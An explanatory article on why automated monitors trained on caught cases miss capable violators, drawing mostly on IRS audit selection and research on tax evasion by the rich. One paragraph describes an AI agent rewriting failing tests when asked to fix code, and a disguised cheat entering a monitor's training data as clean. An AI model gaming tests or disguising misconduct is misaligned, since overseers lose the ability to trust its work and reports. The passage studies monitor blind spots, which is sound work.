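# Why automated monitors catch unsophisticated violators and miss capable ones

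## How a monitor comes to know a violation

A monitor is an automated system that scores people, transactions or the outputs of AI models for likely violations. Tax authorities run monitors over returns, banks over payments, and AI developers over what their models write and do. A monitor selects a small number of cases from a very large set for a person to examine properly, and rarely settles a case by itself. What that person finds is often used to build the monitor's next version.

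That last step could be a problem because violators who hide well turn up less often among the cases found, so a monitor built from those cases may catch careless violators but often miss capable ones. Much of the evidence comes from income tax in the United States, where the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has scored returns by computer for over half a century and also audits some taxpayers at random.

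### One return, from filing to retraining

Suppose a self-employed plumber leaves her cash jobs off her tax return. The selection model, the part of the monitor that ranks cases and selects which ones get a closer look, scores the return first. Her return might score high because her expenses are large for the income she reports. The score only compares her return with others, so the tax agency doesn't yet know whether she did anything wrong.

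The closer look is the examination, which in her case is an audit. An examiner asks for bank statements and compares the deposits with the receipts she declared. The examiner will probably find the cash if she banked it, but may not if she kept it in a drawer.

The examiner then records an outcome, and this record is the label. It depends on how a violation is defined. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022), a study of IRS audit models, treats a return as misreported when it understates the tax by more than $200. A label can also be wrong. An examination failure occurs when an examiner looks at a violation and records it as compliant. A caught case is a violation that the monitor selected and that an examiner examined and recognised.

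Finally, analysts refit the selection model to the labels they have collected. If the examiner found the plumber's cash, returns like hers will score higher next year. If the examiner missed it, her return enters the data as honest and lowers the scores of similar returns. If the monitor never selected her, her return has no label. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data that include outcomes only for the cases someone chose to examine.

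The same steps can apply to an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests instead. A monitor scores the transcript (the log of the agent's instructions, written reasoning and actions), a reviewer reads the highest-scoring transcripts and marks each as misbehaviour or not, and the developer adjusts the monitor to fit those marks. The reviewer can easily recognise the cheat if the agent wrote that it would delete the failing test, but if the change looks like routine tidying, the transcript may well go into the monitor's training data as clean.

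### How the IRS picks returns

The IRS once had hundreds of experienced examiners sort returns by hand. Since 1971 it has used the Discriminant Function, or DIF, a set of formulas that score every individual return for its potential for a change in tax. The highest-scoring returns go to field staff, who read them and may still accept a return as filed, according to *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. In fiscal years 2014 to 2018, the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed closed roughly one million field examinations of individual returns. DIF supplied 45% of them, and the rest came from other programmes, such as those aimed at offshore accounts or dishonest tax preparers. Across the IRS, simple rules also flag some returns automatically, and whistleblowers' tips identify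 a few more.

Newer tools divide the work the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the IRS's AI projects for compliance and fraud. In most of them, the software gives a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to pursue the case. Software may soon do some of the examining too. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) relays a report that the IRS is piloting an AI agent for the later stages of potential fraud cases, after existing models have flagged the return.

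Most IRS audits are operational audits, in which the agency selects taxpayers because it expects a violation. Black and colleagues count about 792,000 operational audits for 2014. The IRS also runs random audits under its National Research Program. It groups returns by reported income, self-employment and tax credits claimed, then draws at random from each group with known sampling weights, so analysts can scale the results up to the whole population. The same study used about 71,900 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014.

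The IRS uses random audits to measure how much tax goes unpaid and to supply the labels for DIF, its main system for scoring returns. It built DIF this way to avoid training the system on its own catches. But in *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) argued that the IRS should use the results of its examinations to improve DIF. The IRS answered that random-audit data already support the models.

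The number of random audits has fallen, however. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts the annual sample at about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 and about 4,000 for 2021. The selection method has also changed. For 2021, 1,500 of the returns came from a draw in which every return had some chance of selection. The other 2,500 were chosen from returns that AI models rated likely to yield a large change in tax, so they are closer to operational audits than to random ones.

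Operational audits are also falling. The tax news site Taxgirl (2026), using the inspector general's figures, reports that the IRS started about 329,000 examinations of people with incomes of $400,000 or less in fiscal 2024 and about 264,000 in fiscal 2025. For people with higher incomes, the number fell from about 58,000 to 43,000. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer audit outcomes they may be unable to train new models reliably, or to retrain old ones when a new law changes how people cheat.

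### Two chances to escape

A violator can escape at selection or at examination. Capability, for the purposes of this subject, is the ability to lower either chance of being found out. It may come from skill, from money, from good advisers or, for an AI model, from general competence. The chance of being caught is then a product:

*p* = *s* × *r*

where *s* is the chance that the monitor selects the violator and *r* is the chance that the examiner, having got the case, recognises the violation. The formula does not assume that the two are independent, since *r* already refers only to violators whom the monitor selected. It does mean that *r* can move when the selection rule changes. A model that picks out blatant cases hands the examiners easy work, and their success rate on those cases will flatter them.

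Suppose there are 1,000 simple violators, like the plumber who banks her cash, and 1,000 who conceal their violations by routing income through layers of companies. The monitor selects each violator in either group with probability 0.1. Examiners recognise a simple violation with probability 0.8 and a concealed one with probability 0.1.

| | Simple | Concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 1,000 | 1,000 |
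| Examined | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled as violations (caught) | 80 | 10 |
| Labelled as compliant | 20 | 90 |
| Never examined, no label | 900 | 900 |

Half of the violators are concealed, but only one in nine of those caught is. Selection didn't cause this skew, because it treated both groups identically. Random audits therefore solve only part of the problem. Choosing taxpayers at random makes *s* equal for everyone, or at least known, but doesn't change *r*. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) found that IRS random audits for 2006 to 2013 missed most evasion through offshore accounts and privately held businesses. Black and colleagues, who chose random audits to avoid selective labels, acknowledge that the data understate evasion at high incomes.

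We also cannot estimate the size of the hidden group from the caught cases alone. Ten concealed violators in the data could come from 1,000 whom examiners mostly fail to recognise, or from 125 whom they recognise as readily as the simple ones. Distinguishing these two possibilities requires an estimate of *r* from a source other than the labels.

### Three claims that need different support

Even if caught violators are less capable than violators as a whole, a monitor trained on them does not necessarily score capable violators too low, and even if it does, it does not necessarily over-examine innocent people who resemble simple violators.

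That caught violators are less capable is a matter of arithmetic, once capability lowers the chance of being caught. Write *x* for a violator's capability. Each violator enters the caught group with weight *p*, so

mean *x* among the caught = mean *x* among all violators + Cov(*x*, *p*) / mean *p*

The covariance is negative whenever more capable violators tend to have a lower *p*, and the average capability of the caught group must then be lower than that of all violators. If simple violators in the example score 0 for capability and concealed ones score 1, the mean score is 0.5 among all violators and 0.11 among those caught.

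The premise still needs evidence, because a capable violator may not bother to hide. Monitors can also select the people best able to pay for advice more often than others. For tax year 2021, the IRS examined 6.6% of individual returns reporting $10 million or more of income and 0.9% of those reporting $1 million to $5 million, according to *Compliance presence*, part of its annual data book. Heavier selection can offset poorer recognition, but in the example the monitor would have to select the concealed group at eight times the rate of the other group to catch equal numbers from each.

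Whether the monitor then scores capable violators too low depends on the data it has and on how its builders treat the labels. Suppose 10,000 tax returns show a plain pattern and 10,000 a layered one, and 1,000 in each group contain violations, which are simple in the plain group and concealed in the layered group. The true violation rate is 10% in both. The IRS examines 1,000 returns of each pattern at random, including 100 with violations in each sample, and examiners recognise 80 of the simple violations and 10 of the concealed ones. A model fitted to these labels will put the risk at 8% for plain returns and 1% for layered ones, because the violations that examiners missed are labelled as compliant.

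Examining layered returns less often than plain ones makes the estimated violation rate among them noisier but does not bias it, as long as the choice of whom to examine within each pattern is unrelated to guilt. Suppose examiners recognise every violation they see, and they check 200 of 10,000 layered returns and 1,000 of 10,000 plain ones. If they find 20 violators in the first group and 100 in the second, the estimated rate is 10% for both. A field officer who sets aside the tidiest-looking returns on a hunch could bias these estimates. An analyst who counts every unexamined return as compliant would also bias them, lowering the rates to 0.2% for layered returns and 1% for plain ones.

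Under some conditions, capable violators do not get low scores. If both kinds of violator report incomes too small for the mortgage interest they deduct, a model trained almost entirely on simple cases can flag both. And if analysts know the recognition rates, they can divide each observed violation rate by its recognition rate, so 8% over 0.8 and 1% over 0.1 both give 10%. As GAO describes, the IRS makes a similar correction to its estimates of unpaid tax by adding what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, though it cannot add what every examiner misses.

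Ordinary performance checks would not expose the error. When the IRS compares candidate DIF formulas, it looks at the no-change rate (the share of audits that end with little or no change in tax), the average change, and the share of audits with a change above some threshold. TIGTA lists these as the measures behind the scores, and all three depend on what examiners found. In the example, the no-change rate is 99% for layered returns and 92% for plain ones, so a formula that sent examiners after the concealed violators would look worse.

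The claim about innocent people also requires a limit on examinations and honest taxpayers who look like simple violators. Suppose the IRS can do only 2,000 audits. With correct scores, the two patterns tie, and if the IRS splits its audits evenly, it examines 900 honest taxpayers of each kind. With the learned scores, all 2,000 audits go to plain returns. The IRS still examines 1,800 honest taxpayers, but all of them filed plain returns.

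This harm disappears if the IRS replaces the fixed budget with a threshold and examines every return whose estimated risk exceeds 5%. Examiners would audit all 20,000 returns if the scores were correct, but with the learned scores they audit only the 10,000 plain ones. Honest taxpayers in that group face the same audits either way, while the concealed violators escape audit. Better features also help, because if the plumber's return carries some mark that honest plumbers' returns lack, extra audits of returns with that mark will fall mostly on people who did underreport.

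## Examinations that miss hidden violations

The worked examples above assumed, for illustration, that examiners recognise one concealed violation in ten. To estimate the real rate, researchers need a way other than audits to learn who was guilty. This became possible in the United States after 2008, when tens of thousands of people admitted to hiding money abroad and economists could look up which of them the IRS had already audited.

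### A missing label and a wrong one

Random audits can fill the visible gap that selective labels leave in the data. A larger random sample doesn't help when an examination misses a violation, because the recorded outcome looks like any other. If examiners recognise a tenth of some kind of evasion, 100,000 random audits will give a very precise estimate, but it will be about a tenth of the true amount.

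Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, split unreported income into three parts. Examiners detect the first part in random audits, and better examiners would have detected the second. No examiner with the same information and procedures could detect the third. Most of the argument over tax evasion by the rich is about how large the third part is and who has it.

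### Detected evasion falls at the very top

The main evidence comes from Guyton and colleagues, two of whom work at the IRS. The December 2025 revision of their study pools 105,167 random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 of people in the top 1% by reported income. Examiners found that taxpayers overall had not reported 4.0% of their true income. The unreported share is between 4% and 5% through most of the income distribution, drops sharply inside the top 0.1%, and is 0.6% in the top 0.01%. The study ranks people by their income after the examiner's corrections, because someone who hides most of their income looks poor on their return.

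The detected rate of under-reporting is by far the lowest among the richest Americans, but their sources of income make it hard to believe that they are the most honest. In the bottom 99%, about 90% of income is wages and pensions, which payers report to the IRS. The IRS estimates that people fail to report only 1% of income that is subject to full reporting and withholding. In the top 0.01%, about two-thirds of income comes from private businesses, capital gains and miscellaneous items, on which the IRS receives much less information. It estimates that 17% of income goes unreported when it receives only some information. Cheating gets easier towards the top, so the detected rate should rise there.

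A breakdown by type of income suggests a reason. Examiners found that 37% of sole proprietors' income was under-reported, but only 5% of income from partnerships and S corporations (private companies whose profits are taxed in the hands of their owners). An audit of a sole proprietor such as the plumber includes the business's accounts, but an audit of a partnership's owner usually does not. The 5% could therefore mean either that these owners are honest or that examiners didn't check the businesses' accounts.

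### People who later came forward

In 2008 the IRS and the Justice Department began pursuing foreign banks for records of Americans' hidden accounts. In 2009 the government opened an amnesty, in which people who disclosed such accounts paid penalties and avoided prosecution. Guyton and colleagues matched 50,020 amnesty participants to their tax returns. They also identified 31,752 people with US addresses who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. Americans with more than $10,000 abroad have had to report it since the 1970s, and earlier research had found that most of these first-time filers had been evading tax.

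The IRS had randomly audited a few of these people before they came forward. It had audited 187 of the first-time filers, and examiners had flagged fewer than 5 of them for failing to report foreign accounts. Examiners had checked the foreign-account reporting of 98 amnesty participants and again flagged fewer than 5.

The figure of 187 makes the examiners look worse than they were, because random audits included no specific check of foreign-account reports before tax year 2009. After the check began, the IRS randomly audited 41 people who later appeared on the list of first-time filers with haven accounts. Examiners again flagged fewer than 5. They therefore recognized at most 4 people in each group, or about 4% of the 98 and 10% of the 41. With samples this small, the true rate could easily be twice as high.

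The lists also leave out the examiners' successes, because an evader whom a random audit had caught would have put their affairs in order and never joined either list. This omission lowers the recognition rate among the people on the lists.

To get around this, Guyton and colleagues went back to the whole random sample and compared, at each income level, the share of people examiners caught with an undeclared foreign account and the share who appear on the disclosure lists. Close to 7% of the top 0.01% are on one of the lists. That is a minimum, since many evaders never came forward, yet the share examiners caught is still far lower. This comparison is more convincing than the earlier one, and it does not depend on the small matched samples.

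Court records give some idea of the obstacles the examiners faced. In 178 prosecuted cases of offshore evasion, 78% of the defendants held the assets through at least one shell company, trust or similar structure, and 35% through several connected ones. Prosecutors probably chose the worst cases, so the shares are likely lower among offshore evaders in general.

### Businesses taxed in their owners' hands

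S corporations and partnerships are called pass-through businesses because they pay no corporate income tax and pass their profits on to their owners' tax returns. The business calculates its profit on its own return and tells each owner what share to declare. An owner can copy that number correctly and still evade tax if the business understated its profit. To detect this, an examiner has to check the business's return, and perhaps several others, since partnerships can own one another.

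Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021) report in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* that when examiners found pass-through income in a random audit, they also audited the business in less than 4% of cases. Those few cases accounted for 58% of the dollars of pass-through under-reporting that examiners detected. Selection must explain part of this, since examiners presumably audited the businesses that already looked suspicious. But the highest earners get about 45% of their reported income through such businesses, so an ordinary random audit left nearly half of that income largely unchecked.

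The IRS once audited a random sample of S corporations directly, for tax years 2003 and 2004. Guyton and colleagues estimate from those 4,515 audits that S corporations under-reported 19.5% of their net income. Examiners who started from the owners' returns had found less than 5% of pass-through income unreported.

Even in these audits, the detected evasion rate among large S corporations (the top tenth by assets) falls from about 15% for most owners to about 5% for owners in the top 0.1%. Either the largest private firms of the richest people are unusually honest, or examiners don't have time to fully audit a business such as a car dealership with many branches.

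Guyton and colleagues studied micro-captive insurance, a scheme they could measure without relying on examiners to detect it. A business owner pays premiums to an offshore insurer that the owner also controls. The business deducts the premiums, and the insurer is in a territory with no income tax. In 2016 the IRS ordered participants to disclose these arrangements, and 12,874 S corporation owners did so for tax years 2017 to 2020. An internal IRS review judged most of the arrangements abusive. Participation rises steeply with income, and at the highest incomes almost all participants own large S corporations, the group that looked most compliant in the random audits.

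This suggests that part of the drop at the top comes from poor detection. It does not show how much income those firms hid, and the disclosures came more than a decade after the audits.

### A part larger than the whole

Operational audits offer another check, and they don't depend on confessions. Between fiscal years 2007 and 2013, examiners in these audits recommended an extra $967 million a year in tax, in 2012 dollars, from the top 0.01% by reported income. The IRS audited about 17% of that group each year. Even if the other 83% owed nothing more, the group as a whole would have underpaid its tax by 1.2%. The estimate from random audits, scaled up to the whole group, was below 0.05%.

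The evasion found in one-sixth of a group cannot exceed the evasion in all of it, so the random audits must have missed some. Guyton and colleagues concede that the gap may not be statistically significant, because the random-audit estimate for such a small group is noisy. They answer that nobody believes the unaudited 83% were fully compliant. If operational audits caught even half of the group's evasion, the true rate would be about 2.4%, and the random-audit data are precise enough to rule out a rate that high.

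The $967 million is also only the amount examiners recommended collecting, and very rich taxpayers contest more than half of the amounts recommended in their audits. Even if appeals eliminated three-quarters of the $967 million, the remainder would be six times the random-audit figure.

The operational audits found much more than the random audits because some were done by specialists in wealthy taxpayers, whereas the random audits followed the routine procedures of the division for small businesses and the self-employed. The chance of recognising a violation, *r* in the formula given earlier, therefore depends on the examination as well as the violator. The IRS chose labels from the random audits because they were free of selection, but those labels came from its more basic kind of examination.

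### Correcting for weak examiners

The IRS uses detection-controlled estimation to correct for what weaker examiners miss. The economist Jonathan Feinstein introduced the method in 1991, and it relies on some examiners finding much more than others.

Suppose managers hand out returns to examiners more or less by chance. Each examiner's pile then hides the same amount of income per return on average. Call it *E*. Examiner *j* finds a share *r*ⱼ of it, so the average amount found is

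*D*ⱼ = *E* × *r*ⱼ

If one examiner finds five times as much per return as another, the difference must come from the examiners, because their piles of returns are alike. The analyst then assumes that the best examiners find everything, so their *r* is 1 and their *D* equals *E*. Finally, the analyst calculates what the audits would have found if the best examiners had done them all.

In a simple example from Reck and colleagues, one examiner in ten finds all evasion and the other nine find 20% of it. Together they find 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%, so the analyst multiplies the detected total by 1/0.28, or about 3.6. The multipliers used in practice are of similar size. For tax year 2001 there were four, from about 2.0 to 4.1, depending on the kind of return and income. For 2008 to 2013, a newer version of the adjustment raised the estimate of under-reporting from 3.8% of true income to 10.7%.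 The random audits therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the income that official statistics count as unreported.

The weak point is the assumption that the best examiners find everything, because the audit results cannot test it. Doubling *E* and halving every *r* would leave each examiner's findings unchanged, so the results would be the same if the best examiners found only half of a total twice as large. The data show only the examiners' recognition rates relative to one another, and the absolute rates depend on assuming that the top rate is 1.

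For offshore accounts, the assumption fails almost completely. If even the best examiner finds nothing, *D* is zero for everyone, and multiplying it by any number still gives zero. To obtain a "John Doe" summons, one of its most effective tools in the crackdown, the IRS had to attest that it could not detect the evasion without a court order.

The failure is less complete for pass-through businesses, because some examiners did open the business's books. But Guyton and colleagues understand from experts that whether they did so depended mostly on procedure and the type of business. Comparing examiners therefore reveals little about what the unopened books would have shown. The UNC Tax Center explains in *New research suggests IRS underestimates tax evasion by wealthiest filers* that the traditional approach is sound only if random audits, once adjusted for examiners' skill, uncover nearly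 all evasion or fall equally short for everyone.

The correction can also err in the other direction. Managers may give suspicious returns to their best examiners, who would then have more hidden violations to find than the average examiner. Some examiners who look thorough may be overzealous, demanding tax that the law does not require.

The method was designed to estimate a national total, but a monitor has to identify individual noncompliant returns. The 2001 version scales up the unreported income that examiners found and adds nothing to returns they passed. A selection model trained on labels corrected this way would still learn to classify successful concealers as compliant. The newer version does assign hidden income to some returns that examiners passed, but assigns little of it to the top of the income distribution. In a technical note to their study, Guyton and colleagues show that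 it allots less unpaid tax to the entire top 0.01% than the IRS found in operational audits of a fraction of that group.

### How much is missing

No one has audited a representative sample of rich taxpayers thoroughly enough to measure what the random audits missed, so Guyton and colleagues estimate it under three sets of assumptions. For offshore accounts, they take a figure for American wealth in tax havens in 2007, assume most of it was hidden, apply a rate of return to get yearly income, and distribute that income across the population. For pass-through businesses, they assume a rate of under-reporting and distribute the unreported income in the same way. They subtract the business-level evasion that random audits had already caught, to avoid counting it twice.

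| | Random audits alone | Low | Benchmark | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wealth in tax havens, 2007 | | $750 billion | $1,058 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Share of it hidden from the IRS | | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Yearly taxable return on it | | 4.65% | 6% | 11% |
| Pass-through business income not reported | | 19.5% | 20% | 26% |
| Top 1%: share of own income not reported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
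| Top 1%: share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

Adding the hidden evasion raises the top 1%'s share of all unreported income by 9 to 33 percentage points. The national total changes much less, growing by 11% to 29%. An analyst could almost ignore the hidden evasion when estimating the total, but not when using the same audits to decide whom to examine.

The range is wide because data are lacking at the very top of the income distribution. The low and benchmark scenarios assume nearly the same overall rate of pass-through evasion but distribute it differently. The low scenario follows the S corporation audits, where detected evasion drops off among the richest owners. The benchmark scenario assumes that owners at every income level under-report at the same rate. Most of the difference between the two pass-through estimates comes from this choice, which rests on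 a judgement about whether the drop in detected evasion reflects a real drop in evasion.

Newer evidence supports the benchmark's offshore assumption. Foreign banks have had to report Americans' accounts since 2014, and researchers using those reports found that the top 0.01% owned about 33% of the wealth that individuals and partnerships held in tax havens. The benchmark assumes about 35%, and the low scenario assumes 23%.

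These figures do not include adjustments from detection-controlled estimation. When Guyton and colleagues add them, their benchmark estimate of the share of income that the top 1% fail to report rises from 9.2% to 17.1%. But it is uncertain who earned the extra income, and the estimated rate for the top 0.1% changes by about 10 percentage points depending on how they distribute it.

### The dispute with Auten and Splinter

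The first version of the study appeared in March 2021, and two months later the economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter circulated a critical comment. According to Reck and colleagues, who wrote the reply, Auten and Splinter thought the size of the study's correction had a built-in upward bias, but they did not dispute that random audits miss offshore and pass-through evasion.

They objected mainly to the multipliers. If an examiner found a lot of unreported income on a return, the examiner was probably thorough, so there is little left to find. Multiplying that amount by three adds income that doesn't exist and pushes the taxpayer into the top 1%. Reck and colleagues agreed that this happens but pointed to the opposite error. In their example, a taxpayer with a typical examiner needs a multiplier of 5 but gets 3.6, so is ranked too low. Which error is larger depends on how many examiners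 are thorough and on who evades.

Guyton and colleagues then tried smaller multipliers for people with larger detected amounts. When they applied these to each person's total income, estimated evasion in the top 1% fell, as Auten and Splinter had predicted. When they applied them to each type of income separately, the estimate barely changed or rose. They preferred the second result because the method is closer to official practice, but the correction remains uncertain because its direction depends on this choice. They later accepted that the criticism had exposed a gap in understanding, and changed their method.

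Auten and Splinter also objected to the benchmark's 20% rate for pass-through businesses. They suggested 15%, partly because a presentation of the S corporation audits had reported 12% to 16%. Reck and colleagues found that those figures came from dividing missing income by the sum of all profits and losses, with losses counted as positive numbers. Dividing by net income instead gave 19%. Reck and colleagues seem right on this point, particularly since the 19% excludes evasion that the S corporation examiners missed.

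In the abstract of the 2021 version, Guyton and colleagues estimated that the top 1% failed to report more than 20% of their true income. The comparable benchmark estimate is now 17.1%, with a range of 14.1% to 21.8% across the three scenarios for hidden evasion.

The quarrel then became part of a larger one about income inequality. Auten and Splinter find that the top 1%'s share of national income has risen far less since the 1960s than Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman had estimated. Unreported income is the largest single source of the disagreement. In a statement on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter*, 2023), Splinter put the top 1%'s share of under-reporting at 16% and criticised his opponents for putting it at nearly 50%.

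Splinter's best argument is about ranking. Piketty, Saez and Zucman distribute hidden income in proportion to the positive income that people report. But about 40% of under-reported business income belongs to people who report negative total income, often because they claim large losses. The proportional rule assigns them none of it, and it assigns more evasion to a taxpayer who starts reporting more honestly.

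The best argument against Auten and Splinter's estimate of a nearly flat top income share comes from Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2023). In *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)*, they note that reported income has become much more concentrated. The top share could have stayed nearly flat only if unobserved income had become much more equal over the same decades, which they find implausible.

Iselin and Reck criticize both sides. They argue that Auten and Splinter's result depends on examiners detecting evasion as well in the top 1% as below it, which the offshore and pass-through evidence contradicts. They also think the proportional rule probably moves too much income to the top. Reck co-wrote the Guyton study and so is not neutral, but in criticizing the proportional rule, he and Iselin partly concede to Auten and Splinter.

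The two sides' estimates are now closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. With detection-controlled estimation included, Guyton and colleagues put the top 1%'s share of unreported income between 21.9% and 39.4%, against about 18% in Auten and Splinter's latest calculations. The 18% figure is hard to defend because it relies on random audits at the incomes where they perform worst. The figures near 39% rely on assumptions that nobody has been able to test. Even the lowest figure in the Guyton range implies that examiners miss capable violators more often than unsophisticated ones, so that conclusion hardly depends on which estimate is more accurate.

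### A leak from a bank

Leaked bank records can reveal tax evaders whom audits miss because examiners don't recognise the evasion, and whom amnesties miss because they don't confess. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Alstadsaeter, Johannesen and Zucman combined leaks from offshore financial institutions with amnesty data and random audits, and matched them to wealth records in Scandinavia. They estimated that people there evade 3% of personal taxes on average, while the wealthiest 0.01% evade 25% to 30%. In the records leaked from HSBC's Swiss bank, this wealthiest group owned 52% of the Scandinavian clients' offshore wealth.

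The leak supports the view that offshore evasion is concentrated at the very top, and that people who come forward are not typical. Among the American first-time filers, the top 0.01% by income owned 21% of the disclosed wealth. This figure is not strictly comparable with the one from the leak, which ranks people by wealth, and clients of one Swiss bank may differ from people who hide money elsewhere.

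The check is also not fully independent, because Zucman co-wrote both studies and the American estimates borrow from the Scandinavian ones. The high scenario uses the Scandinavian distribution of hidden wealth outright, and the benchmark gives that distribution half the weight. Only the low scenario doesn't use it, and that scenario still adds 9 percentage points to the top 1%'s share of unreported income.

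### Old audits and disputed law

Guyton and colleagues limit their findings to the procedures that examiners followed for 2006 to 2013, and stress that random selection did not cause the failure. A random audit that examined the books of every business a taxpayer owned would miss much less. Offshore evasion has probably shrunk since then, because banks now report the accounts. Pass-through evasion may well have grown, because the audit rate for pass-through businesses fell by more than 80% between 2011 and 2019, to about 0.05%. The last random audit programme for partnerships dates from 1982.

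Some of this evasion may be legal. The study counts anything an examiner recommended correcting as evasion, even if the taxpayer didn't mean to cheat. Taxpayers in the bottom 90% dispute 10% to 20% of the money at stake in those recommendations, while those in the top 0.01% dispute more than half. To catch the plumber, an examiner only has to find her unreported cash jobs. But when a partnership shifts income among its members to lower their taxes, the examiner may see the whole arrangement and still not know whether a court would allow it. Courts seldom rule on these arrangements because such partnerships are so rarely audited.

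## What the selection model predicts and what an examination costs

An agency can end up scrutinising capable violators less even when nobody conceals anything and the training data are a representative sample. This can happen simply because its selection model predicts how likely a violation is when the agency cares about how large it is, or because the agency favours examinations that cost little.

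Black and colleagues tested both mechanisms on their 71,900 random audits. They compared taxpayers by income, a rough stand-in for capability, since people with high incomes tend to have more complicated finances and better advisers.

### Four ways to choose a million returns

Black and colleagues fitted each model to three-quarters of the audits, tested it on the remaining quarter, and scaled the results up to the whole country. They set the budget at 0.644% of returns, the IRS's average audit rate in those years, or about 1,125,000 audits a year. Each model scored the returns, and the researchers took the highest-scoring ones until the budget ran out. Examiners had already gone through every return in the sample line by line, so the researchers could look up what each simulated audit would have found.

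The simplest model was a linear discriminant, which adds up weighted features of a return to separate misreported returns from accurate ones. It approximates the older IRS formulas, whose details are confidential. The researchers compared it with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts returns through a series of yes-or-no questions, so a forest can detect combinations of features that a weighted sum misses.

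They trained one forest as a classifier, to predict the probability that a return understates the tax by more than $200, and another as a regression, to predict the amount in dollars. As a benchmark, they worked out which returns someone with perfect knowledge of the examiners' findings would have chosen.

| Model | Ranks returns by | Revenue a year | No-change rate | Revenue per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
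| Linear discriminant | Chance of misreporting | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $5,400 |
| Random forest classifier | Chance of misreporting | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $2,700 |
| Random forest regression | Amount misreported | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $9,100 |
| Perfect knowledge | Amount misreported | $29.40 billion | 0% | $26,100 |

The random forest classifier found a misreport in more than 96% of its audits, yet it raised half as much money as the cruder linear model. It selected nobody in the top fifth of earners (incomes above about $86,000) and concentrated on the lower middle and middle of the distribution. In the random audits, however, misreporting becomes more common as income rises, and the average amount misreported is largest in the top tenth. Almost none of the classifier's choices matched those made with perfect knowledge.

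The regression forest had a no-change rate almost seven times as high but raised more than three times the revenue. It spread audits across income levels much as a selector with perfect knowledge would have, although it picked only 23% of the same returns.

These estimates are less precise than they look. The test set holds about 18,000 returns, so a budget of 0.644% may cover only a hundred or so of them before weighting, and the published comparison gives no margins of error. However, gradient boosting, a different kind of flexible model, gave similar results of $4.05 billion when predicting probabilities and $10.20 billion when predicting amounts.

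### Small and certain, or large and uncertain

A more accurate model can avoid the group with the highest rate of misreporting because a small budget covers only the very top of the ranking. At that level, a group's average rate matters less than whether the model can identify individual misreporters in it with near certainty.

Suppose an agency can audit 50 returns out of 2,000, half of them from low earners and half from high earners. Among the low earners' returns, 50 share a pattern that is wrong 97% of the time, by $3,000 on average. The other 950 are wrong 30% of the time. The high earners' returns are wrong 60% of the time, by $25,000 on average, but nothing on them indicates which ones are wrong. High earners misreport almost twice as often overall (60% against 33%). A model that ranks by probability will still choose the 50 low earners whose returns share the pattern, and the agency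 will recover about $145,000 with a no-change rate of 3%. If the model ranks by expected amount, the agency will audit 50 high earners and recover $750,000, with a no-change rate of 40%.

Nobody in this example hides anything, and the agency's estimates are all correct. Black and colleagues likewise explain their results by noting that the model's predictions are less certain for high earners, so audits move to lower earners simply because their misreports are easier to predict. They suggest the same might happen with blue-collar and white-collar crime.

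Predicting amounts reverses the pattern because the expected amount is the probability of an error multiplied by its size. A 60% chance of a $25,000 error is worth $15,000, while a 97% chance of a $3,000 error is worth $2,910. But more audits then fall on honest people. Almost a quarter of the audits the regression selected found no substantial misreport.

The linear discriminant also ranked returns by the chance of misreporting, so it had the same fault in principle, but its audit rate rose with income. Black and colleagues do not test why, though the likely reason is that a weighted sum cannot isolate a small group of returns with an unusual combination of features. It can capture the fact that misreporting generally increases with income and related features, so it gives high earners high scores. Logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum, behaved similarly and raised $5.42 billion.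 Both models hid the problem with the target. An agency that replaced one of them with a random forest would see its no-change rate fall from 12.8% to 3.5% and could easily mistake that for an improvement.

### Attempts to repair the classifier

Raising the classifier's $200 threshold to target larger errors shifted audits toward high earners only at $10,000. A $1,000 threshold made little difference to who got audited, and at $5,000 the random forest concentrated audits even more on lower incomes. At $10,000 it raised about as much as the regression, with a no-change rate of 64.1%. That rate is probably inflated, because under the study's definitions an audit that finds $9,000 counts as no change when the threshold is $10,000. Some of the net revenue figures in this part of the study don't add up, so the comparison is only approximate.

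Black and colleagues also tried standard fairness constraints, which require a model to treat groups alike in some specified way. When they required the classifier to flag the same share of misreporters at every income level, revenue fell to $0.69 billion and the no-change rate rose to 12.4%. The constraint held across the model's predictions overall but not within the top 0.644%, the only part that determined who got audited.

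A more direct rule, that the audit rate must never fall as income rises, reduced revenue by only about $50 million. But the resulting plan audited everyone from the fourth income decile up at the same rate. It still ranked taxpayers by probability, and it raised less than a third of what the regression raised by ranking them by amount.

The random audits miss some evasion at high incomes, so "perfect knowledge" in this study means knowledge of what examiners found. The missed evasion cannot explain why the classifier avoided the top fifth of incomes, because detected misreporting was most common there. It probably does make the regression's advantage look smaller than it is. Capping misreported amounts at the 99th percentile probably has the same effect, because it limits the influence of extreme cases but also removes part of the reward for finding the largest ones.

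### Audits by letter

In the IRS's actual 2014 audits, unlike the classifier's, the lowest earners faced a higher audit rate than almost anyone with an income below $1 million. After 2010, people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 had higher audit rates than those in any higher income decile. The simulated linear discriminant did not produce this spike at low incomes, which suggests that the scoring formulas were not its main cause.

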